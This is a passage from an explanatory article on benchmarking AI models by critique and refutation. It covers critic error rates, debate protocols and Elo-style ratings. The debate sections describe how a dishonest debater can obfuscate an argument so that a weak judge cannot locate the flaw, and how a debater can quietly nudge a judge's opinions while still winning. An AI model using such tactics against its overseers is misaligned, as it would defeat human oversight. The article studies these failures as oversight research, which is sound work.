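| 10% | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

The bottom row applies to very hard problems. When only 10% of answers are correct, 100 correct answers and 180 wrong ones survive the first critic, so most survivors are wrong even though the critic is good. If a model answered every question in FrontierMath Erdős with GPT-6 Astra's success rate of about 3%, an answer that survived one such critic would be correct about 13% of the time. Critics probably also catch fewer errors on harder problems, which would lower this figure further.

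Shared blind spots limit a group of critics just as they limit a panel of judges. If every available critic misses the errors in 10% of wrong answers, the probability that an answer no critic refutes is correct is at most 0.91 when half of all answers are correct, and at most 0.53 when a tenth are.

The protocol also needs sound adjudicators, because even a low error rate can make many refutations mistaken. Suppose 90% of answers are correct, critics catch 80% of the wrong ones, and adjudicators mistakenly uphold objections to 5% of the right ones. Of 1,000 answers, the protocol refutes 80 wrong ones and 45 right ones, so more than a third of its refutations are mistaken. These mistakes would lower the scores of strong models most, because strong models give the most right answers.

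### A weak judge between two strong debaters

The idea that a weak checker can settle a dispute between strong models comes from research on AI safety. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models by having two of them argue before a human judge, who picks a winner. The proposal depends on what they call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

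One of their examples is a dispute over how many primes there are below some large number. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about the primes below 16. There are six, but Alice says there are seven. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and says there are four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob knows the first figure is right, so he challenges the second. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the two, and she says one is 12 or 13 and the other is 14 or 15. Bob challenges the last pair, and Alice says the prime is 15. The judge, who until now has only checked that her figures add up, sees that 15 is 3 × 5. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about the primes below a trillion takes about 40 rounds and still ends with the judge testing one number.

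Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, gives a general version of this. A judge with limited time who checks one proposed solution can settle problems in a class called NP. Irving and colleagues showed that the same judge can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE by watching a perfectly played debate. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and most researchers believe it is far larger than NP. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy, since no trained model plays perfectly.

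Let H(q, x, y) = 1 if the judge accepts answer x to question q after hearing objection y. In a perfect debate of one exchange, x wins if H(q, x, y) = 1 for *every possible* y, but a critique-resilient answer has to pass only the objections that a few critics raised. The theorem assumes that Bob finds a winning objection whenever one exists, whereas a benchmark's critics may miss one.

Under the 2018 proposal, an honest debater such as Bob may also have to do an astronomical amount of computing to know which half of Alice's count is false. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a manageable (polynomial) number of steps, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially many. These protocols also cover procedures that involve chance, which the original did not.

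*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes one of these protocols. Alice claims that a long procedure, which may include asking people questions, ends in "yes" at least two-thirds of the time. At each step she states the probability that the next bit of the record is a 1. She and Bob, the other debater, both contribute to the random number that then determines the bit, so neither can rig it. Bob may stop the debate at any step and object to Alice's probability. The judge then repeats that step many times and rules for Bob if the observed frequency differs from Alice's probability by more than a set tolerance. If Bob never objects, the last bit is the verdict.

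The number of repetitions depends on K, a measure of how strongly the result reacts to small errors along the way, and not on the length of the procedure. Even K = 1 requires millions of repetitions, so the protocol is better evidence of what is possible in principle than a practical method. Marro and colleagues cite doubly-efficient debate as formal support for checking local claims. It does support the view that a checker can settle one disputed step without being able to solve the problem, but it requires Alice to write out the complete argument in steps that the judge could check, which research papers rarely do.

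Holland and colleagues add that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can nudge the judge's opinion on some other matter. Many different sets of true statements would usually win the debate, so the debater can choose one that has this effect. In their model, small biases in this choice hardly affect the chance of winning, but the information they carry adds up over the rounds. This hardly matters for a benchmark that keeps only the verdict, but it would matter to mathematicians who read the transcripts to learn from them.

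### When nobody can find the flaw

The main objection to debate is the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes described in December 2020. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so hard that neither side can tell which one is false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a number x that is the product of two enormous primes. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and says that no interval contains a factor. Bob can run the Miller-Rabin test and learn that x is not prime. But to say which interval contains a factor, he would have to factor x, and RSA encryption depends on how hard that is. Alice doesn't know which interval it is either. Both of them know that her argument has a flaw, but Bob loses unless he guesses where it is. The problem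 had already arisen on its own in experiments with debate.

Marro and colleagues' rules make this example easier for Bob, because a critic may attack the conclusion and ignore the steps. Fermat's little theorem implies that if 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1, but the remainder is 64. This calculation is a short proof that 91 is not prime, and it doesn't use the factors 7 and 13. The Miller-Rabin test provides similar evidence for enormous numbers. Few theorems offer such a shortcut. A critic that has good reason to think a 100-page proof is wrong somewhere, but cannot say where, has nothing to submit.

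In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose in reply, Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's subclaims instead of having to find the false part. Alice then has to pick a subclaim and say whether his probability for it is too high or too low. Suppose she offers 100 subclaims, of which exactly one is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob can say that each is 99% likely to be true and that they are certainly not all true. Alice will most likely pick a true one, where Bob's probability is off by only one percentage point. Her reward is proportional to his error, so she gets almost nothing. If she does the same a level down, the error shrinks to about 1 in 10,000. The main theorem shows that Bob can always find probabilities that keep Alice's average reward close to what she gets by telling the truth, without using much more computing than she does.

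Bob could defeat a correct argument by slightly lowering his confidence in many subclaims at once, so the theorem guarantees an honest Alice a win only if her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number and smaller is better. For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 for this argument, however many studies there are.

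A mathematical proof is much more sensitive to errors in its parts. If it needs all of its q parts, and each has a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as qε, so ρ equals q. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show a saving over checking the complete argument only when ρ is much smaller than q. Their method therefore suits conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, and helps least with a chain of deductions. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, because it cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

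The theorem itself counted as correct until three of the authors found an error in an earlier preprint. The error came from the way the paper defined stability. The three corrected it, and the version of July 2026 has the new definition.

### Whether models can find counterexamples

All these arguments depend on a capable critic, and early measurements were discouraging. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduced REFUTE, a benchmark built from 324 wrong programs that people had submitted to Codeforces, a website for programming contests. The errors were subtle, and the typical program had passed 17 test cases before it failed. The model received the problem and the wrong program, and had to write a script that printed an input on which the program would fail. A validator checked that the input obeyed the problem's rules. The grader then ran the wrong program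 and a correct one on the input and compared their outputs, so it needed no list of approved counterexamples. This is useful because a wrong program usually has many.

OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model in the test, refuted at most 8.9% of the programs on its own, though its contest rating suggests it could have solved nearly half of the same problems from scratch. DeepSeek-R1 refuted at most 8.6% and could have solved an estimated 44%. Showing o3-mini a correct solution raised its score only to 9.3%, and letting models run code and see the results did not consistently help. A critic that catches 9% of errors is almost useless for grading, because surviving it raises the probability that an answer is correct only from 0.50 to 0.52.

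These figures are from February 2025 and are a poor guide to the critics of late 2026. They were also low partly because Sinha and colleagues favoured wrong programs that had passed the contest's own tests, and discarded those that random inputs could break. Even so, skill at solving problems does not guarantee skill at refuting wrong solutions, so researchers have to measure how many errors a critic catches. Marro and colleagues report much more encouraging results, with a stronger model agreeing with 88% to 96% of each critic's verdicts. Even GPT-3.5, which answered only 16% of questions correctly, reached 95%. But an agreement rate does not separate missed errors from false objections, and the calculations above need each separately.

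### Whether a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems, where hidden tests determine whether a program is right, and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the answer must match a hidden grid exactly. A strong model, the proposer, wrote an answer. The same model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed with the answer and gave its reasons. A weaker judge with access to the problem and the answer ruled on whether the answer was right. For comparison, the judge also made rulings based on the proposer's defense of its answer, without a critic. Neither role required the model to argue for a position it had judged false.

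The paper gives each kind of error as a share of all cases. The rates below are the critics' figures divided by the number of wrong or right answers.

| Critic / judge | Task | Wrong answers the critic objected to | Right answers the critic objected to | Judge's error rate without a critic | Judge's error rate with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 78% | 1% | 19.2% | 8.3% |
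| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | code | 73% | 5% | 19.5% | 12.1% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 49% | 3% | 30.3% | 19.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | code | 47% | 4% | 18.1% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | code | 63% | 16% | 23.6% | 22.4% |

So these critics missed between a fifth and a half of the wrong answers, but the answers they accepted were still more likely to be right. With the larger Qwen critic, 74% of all answers were right, compared with 91% of those it accepted. With Opus 4.6, the figures were 60% and 74%. Four of the five critics seldom objected to a right answer, but the fifth did so one time in six, so a protocol needs someone to check the objections.

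The critic clearly helped the judge in the first three pairings and made no detectable difference in the last two. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. They had Claude Opus review a sample of transcripts for signs of checking. It found that gpt-oss-20B had done some checking of its own in 82% of the correct verdicts it reached without a critic, but in 31% of those it reached with one. No person verified these reviews, and there were only five pairings, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

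Two transcripts show the difference. In one problem, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected only totals below n, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the Qwen judge retraced the sample inputs and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge made up a test with three nodes, saw that the program returned a tree with a total of 5 when asked for less, and rejected the program. In the other problem, the proposer's program printed 4 for the input n = 0, where the right answer is 1. The critic named this input, but the gpt-oss-20B judge wrote out a table that wrongly showed the program treating zero as a special case, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

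That second judge had a valid witness and could have settled the question by running a few lines of code. But it was ruling on the whole answer after reading a long exchange. Marro and colleagues' adjudicator decides only whether the critic's specific claim holds, a narrower task that this experiment did not test.

The benefit also depends on how poorly the judge does alone. With the larger Qwen critic, the gain over hearing only the proposer was 14 points on macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. The gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge, to 3.3 with a judge as large as the critic, and to a statistically insignificant 1.9 with both changes. Further rounds of argument added nothing. In the three pairings where the critic helped, judges who saw only its opening statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate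 in 94% to 99% of cases, so a benchmark that needs only a verdict can skip the rebuttals.

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out that most studies of debate and critique measure whether the judge rejects flawed solutions, but few measure whether it identifies the actual flaw. A judge that rejects a bad proof because of an imaginary error is marked correct, yet it may do no better than chance on the next proof. They assembled solutions from five fields, including medicine and mathematics, in which experts had marked the specific errors, so that researchers can check whether a critic has found the real error.

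Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of their main experiment for a related reason. In one trial debate, a critic confirmed the arithmetic but not the interpretation of the problem, and approved a wrong final number that an answer key would have exposed. In another, the critic accepted the step the whole argument depended on without checking it. An answer key would not have exposed that mistake, because the final number was right.

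## A protocol for grading by refutation, step by step

Critique-Resilient Benchmarking is a procedure for ranking models by this standard without an answer key or human question writers. Marro and colleagues presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, along with a trial in which eight language models questioned one another about mathematics. Each model wrote questions, answered the other models' questions, looked for errors and voted on disputes between other models. People ruled only on disputes that split the vote.

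### From question to verdict

One of the models, the author, receives a field of mathematics and writes a question in it with a complete solution. Before submitting them, it checks its work and revises it if necessary, for up to five rounds. Models check and revise their answers and critiques in the same way, and a model that never passes its own check fails that task.

Every other model may then challenge both the question and the author's solution, and a single upheld objection removes the question. Without this screening, an author could beat every other model by asking something impossible, or something so vague that the author could find fault with any answer. Requiring the author to supply a sound solution makes both strategies difficult.

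The screening also limits what authors can ask. An open problem can pass only if its author has solved it, or has written a false solution that no other model refutes. This limits the difficulty of the questions to roughly what the best author can solve.

A question that passes goes to the other seven models. Each answerer's attempt at a question is an episode. An answerer that produces no answer loses the episode. Otherwise, the question's author reads the answer and either accepts it, which gives the answerer an immediate win, or attacks it. Only the author may attack at this stage, so each answer faces one critic, while the author's own solution faced seven.

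The result of a successful attack depends on the kind of claim it makes.

| Claim | Example of a witness | Result if upheld against the author's solution | Result if upheld in a later episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is incorrect | a counterexample to a lemma | the question is out | the author wins |
| The answer is obscure | a major step with no justification | the question is out | the author wins |
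| The question is ill-posed | two readings that lead to different answers | the question is out | the question is out, with all its episodes |

A critique may contain several claims, and its author wins if at least one material error stands. This could tempt an author to list dozens of doubtful objections, so the rules reject a critique that makes too many claims. Marro and colleagues saw no such critiques.

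The critic and the defender of the answer then debate for up to five turns each, and either may concede early. The debate is meant to make the disputed claim precise enough to check. Afterwards, the six models that took no part vote on the claim. They uphold it if the critic has found a real flaw, even if the critic was wrong about something else or the defender repaired the flaw during the debate. They reject it if the answer is right, if the complaint concerns only presentation, or if the answer has a flaw other than the one the critic named. They may also say that they cannot tell.

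A unanimous verdict is final, and a person decides when the judges disagree. In this trial, a panel could count as split even when its members agreed on the result. For example, one judge might find all of a critic's claims valid and another only some of them. Both verdicts uphold the critique, but Marro and colleagues treated them as different and sent the case to a person. If the person can't decide either, the episode doesn't count.

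### One dispute from start to finish

Marro and colleagues publish screenshots of a dispute about a question in operator theory, concerning a compact self-adjoint operator T on a Hilbert space, which may have infinitely many dimensions. Such an operator stretches the space along perpendicular directions, by a factor λ₁ in one direction, λ₂ in the next, and so on. Answering the question requires proving that these factors approach zero, stating when the sum of their squares is finite, and explaining why that condition matters.

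The answer dealt correctly with the first two parts. In the third, it wrote that operators satisfying the condition have a well-defined "trace norm" and gave the formula

√(|λ₁|² + |λ₂|² + |λ₃|² + …).

This is the Hilbert-Schmidt norm. The trace norm, which also measures the overall size of an operator, is |λ₁| + |λ₂| + |λ₃| + …. If the factors are 3, 4 and then all zeros, the Hilbert-Schmidt norm is √(9 + 16) = 5 and the trace norm is 3 + 4 = 7. If they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the Hilbert-Schmidt norm is about 1.28 but the trace norm is infinite. An operator can therefore satisfy the condition and have no finite trace norm, so the answer's mistake is more than a mix-up of names.

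The critic, called Alice in the transcript, agreed that the first two parts were essentially correct and pointed out the confusion in the third. She also objected to a sentence that described all these operators as integral operators of a certain type, which is true only in particular spaces of functions. Anyone who looks up the two norms can settle the objection to part three without reading the proof in part one.

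Bob, the defender, conceded both points. Five of the six judges upheld the critique with the highest possible confidence. The sixth, GPT-3.5, voted that the answer was correct, with a confidence of 4 out of 5, even though its explanation concluded that Alice's critique was valid. That one vote was enough to send the dispute to a person.

Under the rules the critique should stand, and the author wins the episode. An examiner would probably have taken off a mark or two for the error, since the proof and the condition were right. The protocol gives no partial credit, so an answer with one false remark in its commentary loses just as a completely wrong answer does.

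### The trial run

Marro and colleagues took 44 fields from the standard classification of mathematics, leaving out those mainly about physics, computer science or history. Each of the eight models wrote one question per field, 352 in all. Each question had seven answerers, which gave 2,464 possible question-answer pairs.

Each model had up to five attempts to write a valid question in each of 44 fields. The four strongest models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale, succeeded in every field. GPT-4o succeeded in 37, Llama 4 Maverick in 35, Phi-4 in 15 and GPT-3.5 in 8. Of the 81 questions that were excluded, 80 had passed a check by the model that wrote them but were rejected after another model objected, so weak models were very poor at noticing their own mistakes. The remaining 271 questions produced 1,897 episodes. About two-thirds of these used questions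 by the four strongest models, and 56 used questions by GPT-3.5.

| How the episode ended | Episodes | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| The answerer gave no answer | 78 | author |
| The author accepted the answer | 1,201 | answerer |
| All judges upheld the author's claim | 566 | author |
| All judges rejected the author's claim | 10 | answerer |
| The judges split and a person upheld the claim | about 27 | author |
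| The judges split and a person rejected the claim | about 15 | answerer |

The last two figures come from subtracting the other rows from each side's total wins. They are approximate because Marro and colleagues report sending 44 answer disputes to people, two more than those totals allow.

People also ruled on 17 disputes from the screening and 125 from preliminary experiments and earlier attempts at questions, bringing the total to 186. The adjudicators had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science. They could use any tool, including language models, and could skip disputes outside their competence. A second person reviewed any verdict given with low confidence, and a third broke ties. The work took about 90 hours, or roughly half an hour per dispute if that figure covers all 186. Running the models cost about $2,300, including preliminary studies.

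The protocol saves a lot of human labour. The answerers produced 1,819 answers, and people would have needed about 900 hours to check them all, even if checking a whole answer took no longer than checking one claim.

### Whether the surviving answers were right

After the main experiment, Marro and colleagues used GPT-5.4, a considerably stronger model than the eight in the trial, as a stand-in for the truth. OpenAI released it on 5 March 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*). GPT-5.4 judged whether each model's answers were correct and whether it agreed with each model's critiques. It also compared surviving answers to the same question, including the question author's own, to find pairs that could not both be right.

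The table shows these judgments next to the share of answers that survived. The survival figures are minimums, calculated from the number of answers available for pairwise comparison.

| Model | Answers that survived | Answers GPT-5.4 judged correct | Critiques GPT-5.4 agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale | 98% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 97% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97% | 97% | 96% |
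| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56% | 45% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 39% | 88% |
| Phi-4 | 39% | 32% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 16% | 95% |

The share of answers that survived is close to the share GPT-5.4 judged correct for the four strongest models and for GPT-4o. For Llama 4 Maverick, Phi-4 and GPT-3.5, more answers survived than GPT-5.4 judged correct. If GPT-5.4's percentages cover the same 271 questions, it judged at least 72 of these three models' 321 surviving answers wrong, more than a fifth.

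The protocol looks better when surviving answers are compared in pairs. GPT-5.4 judged 160 of the 3,779 pairs incompatible, or 4.23%. The rate was between 14.5% and 18.3% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs drawn from the four strongest models. Marro and colleagues conclude that fewer wrong answers get through as the critics improve. But pairs from the four strongest models lower the overall rate, since they make up 42% of the total and only three of them are incompatible. Among the remaining pairs, the rate is 7.1%.

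This comparison can also miss many errors. Two proofs of a true theorem never contradict each other, even if one is invalid, and five of the paper's eight sample questions ask for a proof. Two models that make the same mistake will also agree. The rate of incompatible pairs therefore puts no upper limit on how many wrong answers survived.

Marro and colleagues take the high agreement on critiques, even for GPT-3.5, as evidence that finding errors is easier than answering. They also report an F1 score for each critic, and this raises a doubt. F1 equals 2a / (2a + e), where a is the number of agreements on one chosen verdict and e is the number of disagreements. It ignores agreements on the opposite verdict. If there are no such agreements, the agreement rate is A = a / (a + e), and it follows that

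F1 = 2A / (1 + A).

For GPT-3.5 this gives 2 × 0.953 / 1.953 = 0.976, which is the reported score. The other seven scores are within 0.002 of the formula, so nearly all of the agreements must have been on the same verdict. The count may have covered only objections, in which case it does not measure errors that the critics missed. Or it may have consisted mostly of correct answers that the critics approved, in which case a critic that approved everything would have scored almost as well. Either way, these agreement rates do not show that weak critics can tell right answers from wrong ones.

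GPT-5.4 may also share mistakes with the models it checked. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models, because it approves a wrong answer when it would have made the same error. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own developer or family. OpenAI made GPT-5.4 and three of the eight models in the trial, so some of the percentages in the table are probably too high.

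Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 more cautiously in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*. They compared its verdicts on 200 randomly chosen solutions with those of a cheaper automatic filter, and settled the disagreements by hand. This would miss any error that both systems made, but it avoids assuming that the stronger model is always right. Marro and colleagues don't describe a similar check.

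### Answers that nobody challenged

Answerers won 1,226 episodes. In 1,201 of them (98%), the win depended on one model, the author, accepting the answer. No judge or human adjudicator looked at those answers during the trial.

An author should be a better critic than an ordinary judge, because it has already written a solution that survived seven other critics. The finance experiment in *No Free Labels* showed that judges do much better on questions they can answer themselves. But a correct solution is of limited help in checking a proof that uses a different approach.

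*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models miss errors in such proofs. Mathematicians marked the errors in 888 model-written proofs, for problems from undergraduate courses up to doctoral qualifying exams. GPT-5.2, one of the strongest authors in the trial, accepted 35% of the invalid proofs and rejected 33% of the valid ones. A critic in the protocol has to reject an invalid proof and also explain the flaw properly, which GPT-5.2 did in only 51% of cases. The newer GPT-5.5 still accepted 27% of the invalid proofs.

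These rates overstate the problem for ordinary answers, because Kong and colleagues kept proofs that an automatic verifier had found difficult to judge. The verifiers also had no solution of their own to compare. Still, plausible errors matter most to a benchmark of strong models. The results were no better at research level in *LemmaBench* (2026), where experts reviewed 44 proofs that a model judge had accepted. The experts confirmed between 67% and 83% of the proofs, depending on which model had written them.

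*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) examines how models come to approve flawed proofs. Sometimes the model repeats the bad step word for word and labels it valid. At other times it detects a missing argument, fills it in and grades the proof as if it had included it. Every model in the study made both errors, though smaller models accepted more flawed proofs.

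Different instructions helped a good deal. Naik and colleagues used a search to produce 12 prompts, each telling the model to check a proof in a different way. One asked the model to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial, which applies the second habit. No single prompt was enough, but together they led a fairly small model, GPT-OSS-120B, to identify 137 of 140 errors. The exact figure is uncertain because another model had located most of those errors and no human had checked its work. With some of the prompts, GPT-OSS-120B also reported errors in correct proofs more than a third of the time.

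A similar approach would suit grading by refutation. The author could attack each answer several times with different instructions, and the adjudicators would throw out the false alarms. Kong and colleagues obtained a comparable gain by running their own trained verifier eight times and accepting a proof only if every run approved it. This raised the share of invalid proofs it caught from 77% to 85%, while the share of valid proofs it accepted fell only from 81% to 79%. People could also examine a random sample of the accepted answers. Examining a hundred would take about 50 hours at the trial's pace and give a direct estimate of how many errors the authors had missed.

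### Panels that nearly always uphold the claim

The judges were unanimous in 576 disputes and upheld the author's claim in 566 of them, or 98%. A judge that upheld every claim without reading it would have matched the panel in those 566, so high agreement between judges is weak evidence of skill when one verdict is so common.

Most of the claims were probably valid, because most of the targets were easy. The survival figures imply that the four strongest models lost at most 29 of their 908 episodes as answerers. At least 642 of the authors' 671 wins therefore came against the four weaker models, whose answers were often plainly wrong. When the judges disagreed, people upheld only about 64% of the claims. A panel that judged mainly strong models would see more of these disputes, and its record on obvious errors is weak evidence of how well it would handle them.

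The instructions to the judges also favour the critic, because judges must treat a concession by the defender as confirmation of the critique. Bob was right to concede the point about the trace norm. But if a weak model with a correct answer gives in to a confident, mistaken objection, the judges will reject that answer.

Unanimity among six models is also less reassuring than it sounds. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The models tended to fail on the same items. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that a panel is worth as

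k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ = 0.391, nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and six would be worth about 2.0. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

Judges may do better in this protocol because mathematical errors are less a matter of opinion than the meaning of everyday sentences. But the trial didn't measure how much better, since people never saw the disputes on which the panel agreed. If unanimous verdicts were wrong as often as in Kohli's test, about 50 of the 576 would be wrong.

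### The level of the questions

Marro and colleagues designed the protocol for problems that people can no longer write, solve or check, but the sample questions in their paper, one from each model, are well within human ability. GPT-3.5's question was to find the radical of the ideal generated by x² − 4, a standard exercise in a first course on abstract algebra. The expression factors into (x − 2)(x + 2) with no repeated factor, so the ideal is its own radical.

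GPT-5.2's question is harder but just as familiar to specialists. It is about Arnold's cat map, a standard textbook example in dynamical systems, which stretches a doughnut-shaped surface and folds it back onto itself. The task is to prove that repeating the map mixes the surface thoroughly and to find the map's entropy, which is the logarithm of (3 + √5)/2, or about 0.96. Claude Opus 4.5's question is to find the singular points and genus of a particular curve, a typical exercise in algebraic geometry.

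A mathematician in the right field could have written an answer key for any of these questions. They were also easy for the strongest models, whose answers GPT-5.4 judged correct at least 97% of the time. The trial therefore shows that the procedure can be carried out at modest cost on problems that did not need it. It did not test whether people can settle a dispute about a proof that none of them could have written or followed as a whole. Marro and colleagues study that question indirectly by having weak models rule on disputes between strong ones.

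The eight models are also well behind the current ones. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues maintain a set of research-level benchmarks, and in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) they report that the best score rose in about a year from just under 20% (GPT-5) to 80.6% (GPT-6.1 Sol). Models of that strength could write much harder questions for one another. Marro and colleagues are now building a larger mathematics benchmark on the same protocol.

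## Turning wins and losses into ratings

The trial by Marro and colleagues produced 1,897 episodes, each won by an answerer or an author. Ranking the answerers by the share of episodes they won, the simplest method, is misleading when they face questions of different difficulty. Suppose model X answers an easy question correctly 90% of the time and a hard one 50% of the time, while the rates for model Y are 75% and 25%. X is better at both, but if each model gets 100 questions, and 80 of X's are hard while 80 of Y's are easy, X wins 58 episodes and Y wins 65.

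The trial had a mild version of this problem because no model answered its own questions. The four strongest models wrote 176 of the 271 questions. GPT-3.5 faced all 176, which made up 67% of its episodes. GPT-5.2 skipped the 44 it had written, so the strongest models' questions made up only 58% of its episodes. If those questions were harder than the rest, raw win rates make GPT-5.2 look better than it is.

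An examiner who knew which questions were hard could compare the models on hard and easy questions separately. When nobody can label difficulty, the examiner has to estimate it from the same wins and losses used to estimate the models' abilities.

### The Bradley-Terry and Rasch models

The standard method treats each answer as a contest between an answerer and a question. It assumes that the answerer's odds of winning, meaning the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, are u/v, where u is a positive number for the answerer and v is one for the question. The chance of winning is then u/(u + v). Writing u as exp(ability) and v as exp(difficulty), and dividing top and bottom by u, gives

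P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Ernst Zermelo had already used it for tournaments in the 1920s. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects many other ways to derive the same formula.

The formula implies that the ratio between two answerers' odds is the same on every question. X's odds are 9 to 1 on the easy question and 1 to 1 on the hard one, while Y's are 3 to 1 and 1 to 3, so X's odds are three times Y's on both. This may not hold for real models, for example if one is better at geometry and the other at algebra.

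The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch used the same formula for school tests, with students in place of models. *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage* (2018) describes the Rasch model as a Bradley-Terry model whose contestants form two groups, such as students and questions, with contests only between the groups.

*Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model* (2024) also turns test results into contests between questions. Suppose an answerer gets exactly one of two questions right. The odds that it was the first are

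exp(ability − difficulty₁) / exp(ability − difficulty₂) = exp(difficulty₂ − difficulty₁).

The answerer's ability cancels out, so getting one question right and the other wrong is evidence about which question is easier, however good the answerer is. Getting both right or both wrong adds nothing to this comparison. Researchers also apply models of this kind to benchmarks that have answer keys. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used an extended version to examine 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks and found significant shortcomings in how well the benchmarks measure ability.

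### From odds to Elo points

Ratings are logarithms of odds. X's odds are three times Y's, so X's ability is higher by ln 3, or 1.10. Both models' odds are nine times as high on the easy question as on the hard one, so the questions differ in difficulty by ln 9, or 2.20.

Many leaderboards convert these units to Elo points, which come from chess. A lead of 400 Elo points means 10 to 1 odds of winning, which is ln 10, or about 2.303, in the formula's units. One unit is therefore about 174 Elo points (400/2.303).

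| | Rating in the formula's units | Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.55 | 1,595 |
| Model Y | −0.55 | 1,405 |
| Easy question | −1.65 | 1,214 |
| Hard question | 0.55 | 1,595 |

X and the hard question have the same rating, so X wins half the time. Y is 191 points above the easy question and wins 75% of the time.

Only the differences between these ratings are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every row would leave all four probabilities unchanged, so the analyst has to choose a zero point. The table sets the two models' average at 1,500, while Marro and colleagues make their answerers' ratings add up to zero before converting them. Their conversion allows different constants for answerers and authors, so subtracting an author's Elo from an answerer's may not give a meaningful lead.

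Even differences between ratings can be estimated only if there is some overlap in the questions the models answer. If X had answered only the hard question and Y only the easy one, any gap between their ratings could fit the results, because the difficulties of the questions could be adjusted to match. In the trial, seven models answered every question, so all their ratings can be compared.

### Difficulty as an author's strength plus a term for the question

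Marro and colleagues split a question's difficulty into two parts, the author's strength and a term for the single question:

P(answerer wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(answerer strength − author strength − question term))).

With eight answerers, eight authors and 271 questions, there are 287 numbers to estimate from 1,897 outcomes, only seven per question. The outcomes also can't separate an author's strength from its question terms, because raising the strength by 1 and lowering all of that author's question terms by 1 changes no probability.

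How a question's difficulty is split between its author's strength and the question's own term depends on a prior, which is a distribution describing which values are plausible before any results come in. Marro and colleagues use normal (bell-shaped) priors centred on zero and look for the ratings that best balance the prior against the outcomes. Because the prior pulls the question terms towards zero, an author's strength ends up close to the average difficulty of its questions.

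The smaller a prior's standard deviation, the more strongly it pulls estimates toward its mean. The standard deviations are 4.48 units for answerers, 5.76 for authors and 1 for question terms. Marro and colleagues chose the first two by empirical Bayes, which picks the values that make the observed outcomes most probable, and fixed the third arbitrarily. The third value matters because it puts about 95% of an author's questions within two units, or 350 Elo points, of that author's average. An author that writes a routine exercise in one field and a very hard problem in another would fit this assumption poorly.

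### A model that never loses

Without a prior, a model that wins every episode has no finite rating, because a higher rating always fits its record better. For example, if it wins 100 episodes on questions of difficulty 0, a rating of 5 gives this record a probability of 51%, and a rating of 10 gives it 99.5%.

With a prior there is a best rating, but it depends on the prior. The table shows the result for the same 100 wins.

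| Prior | Rating | Elo points above the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, width 1 | 3.36 | 584 |
| Logistic | 4.62 | 802 |
| Normal, width 4.48 | 5.84 | 1,014 |
| Normal, width 10 | 7.23 | 1,256 |

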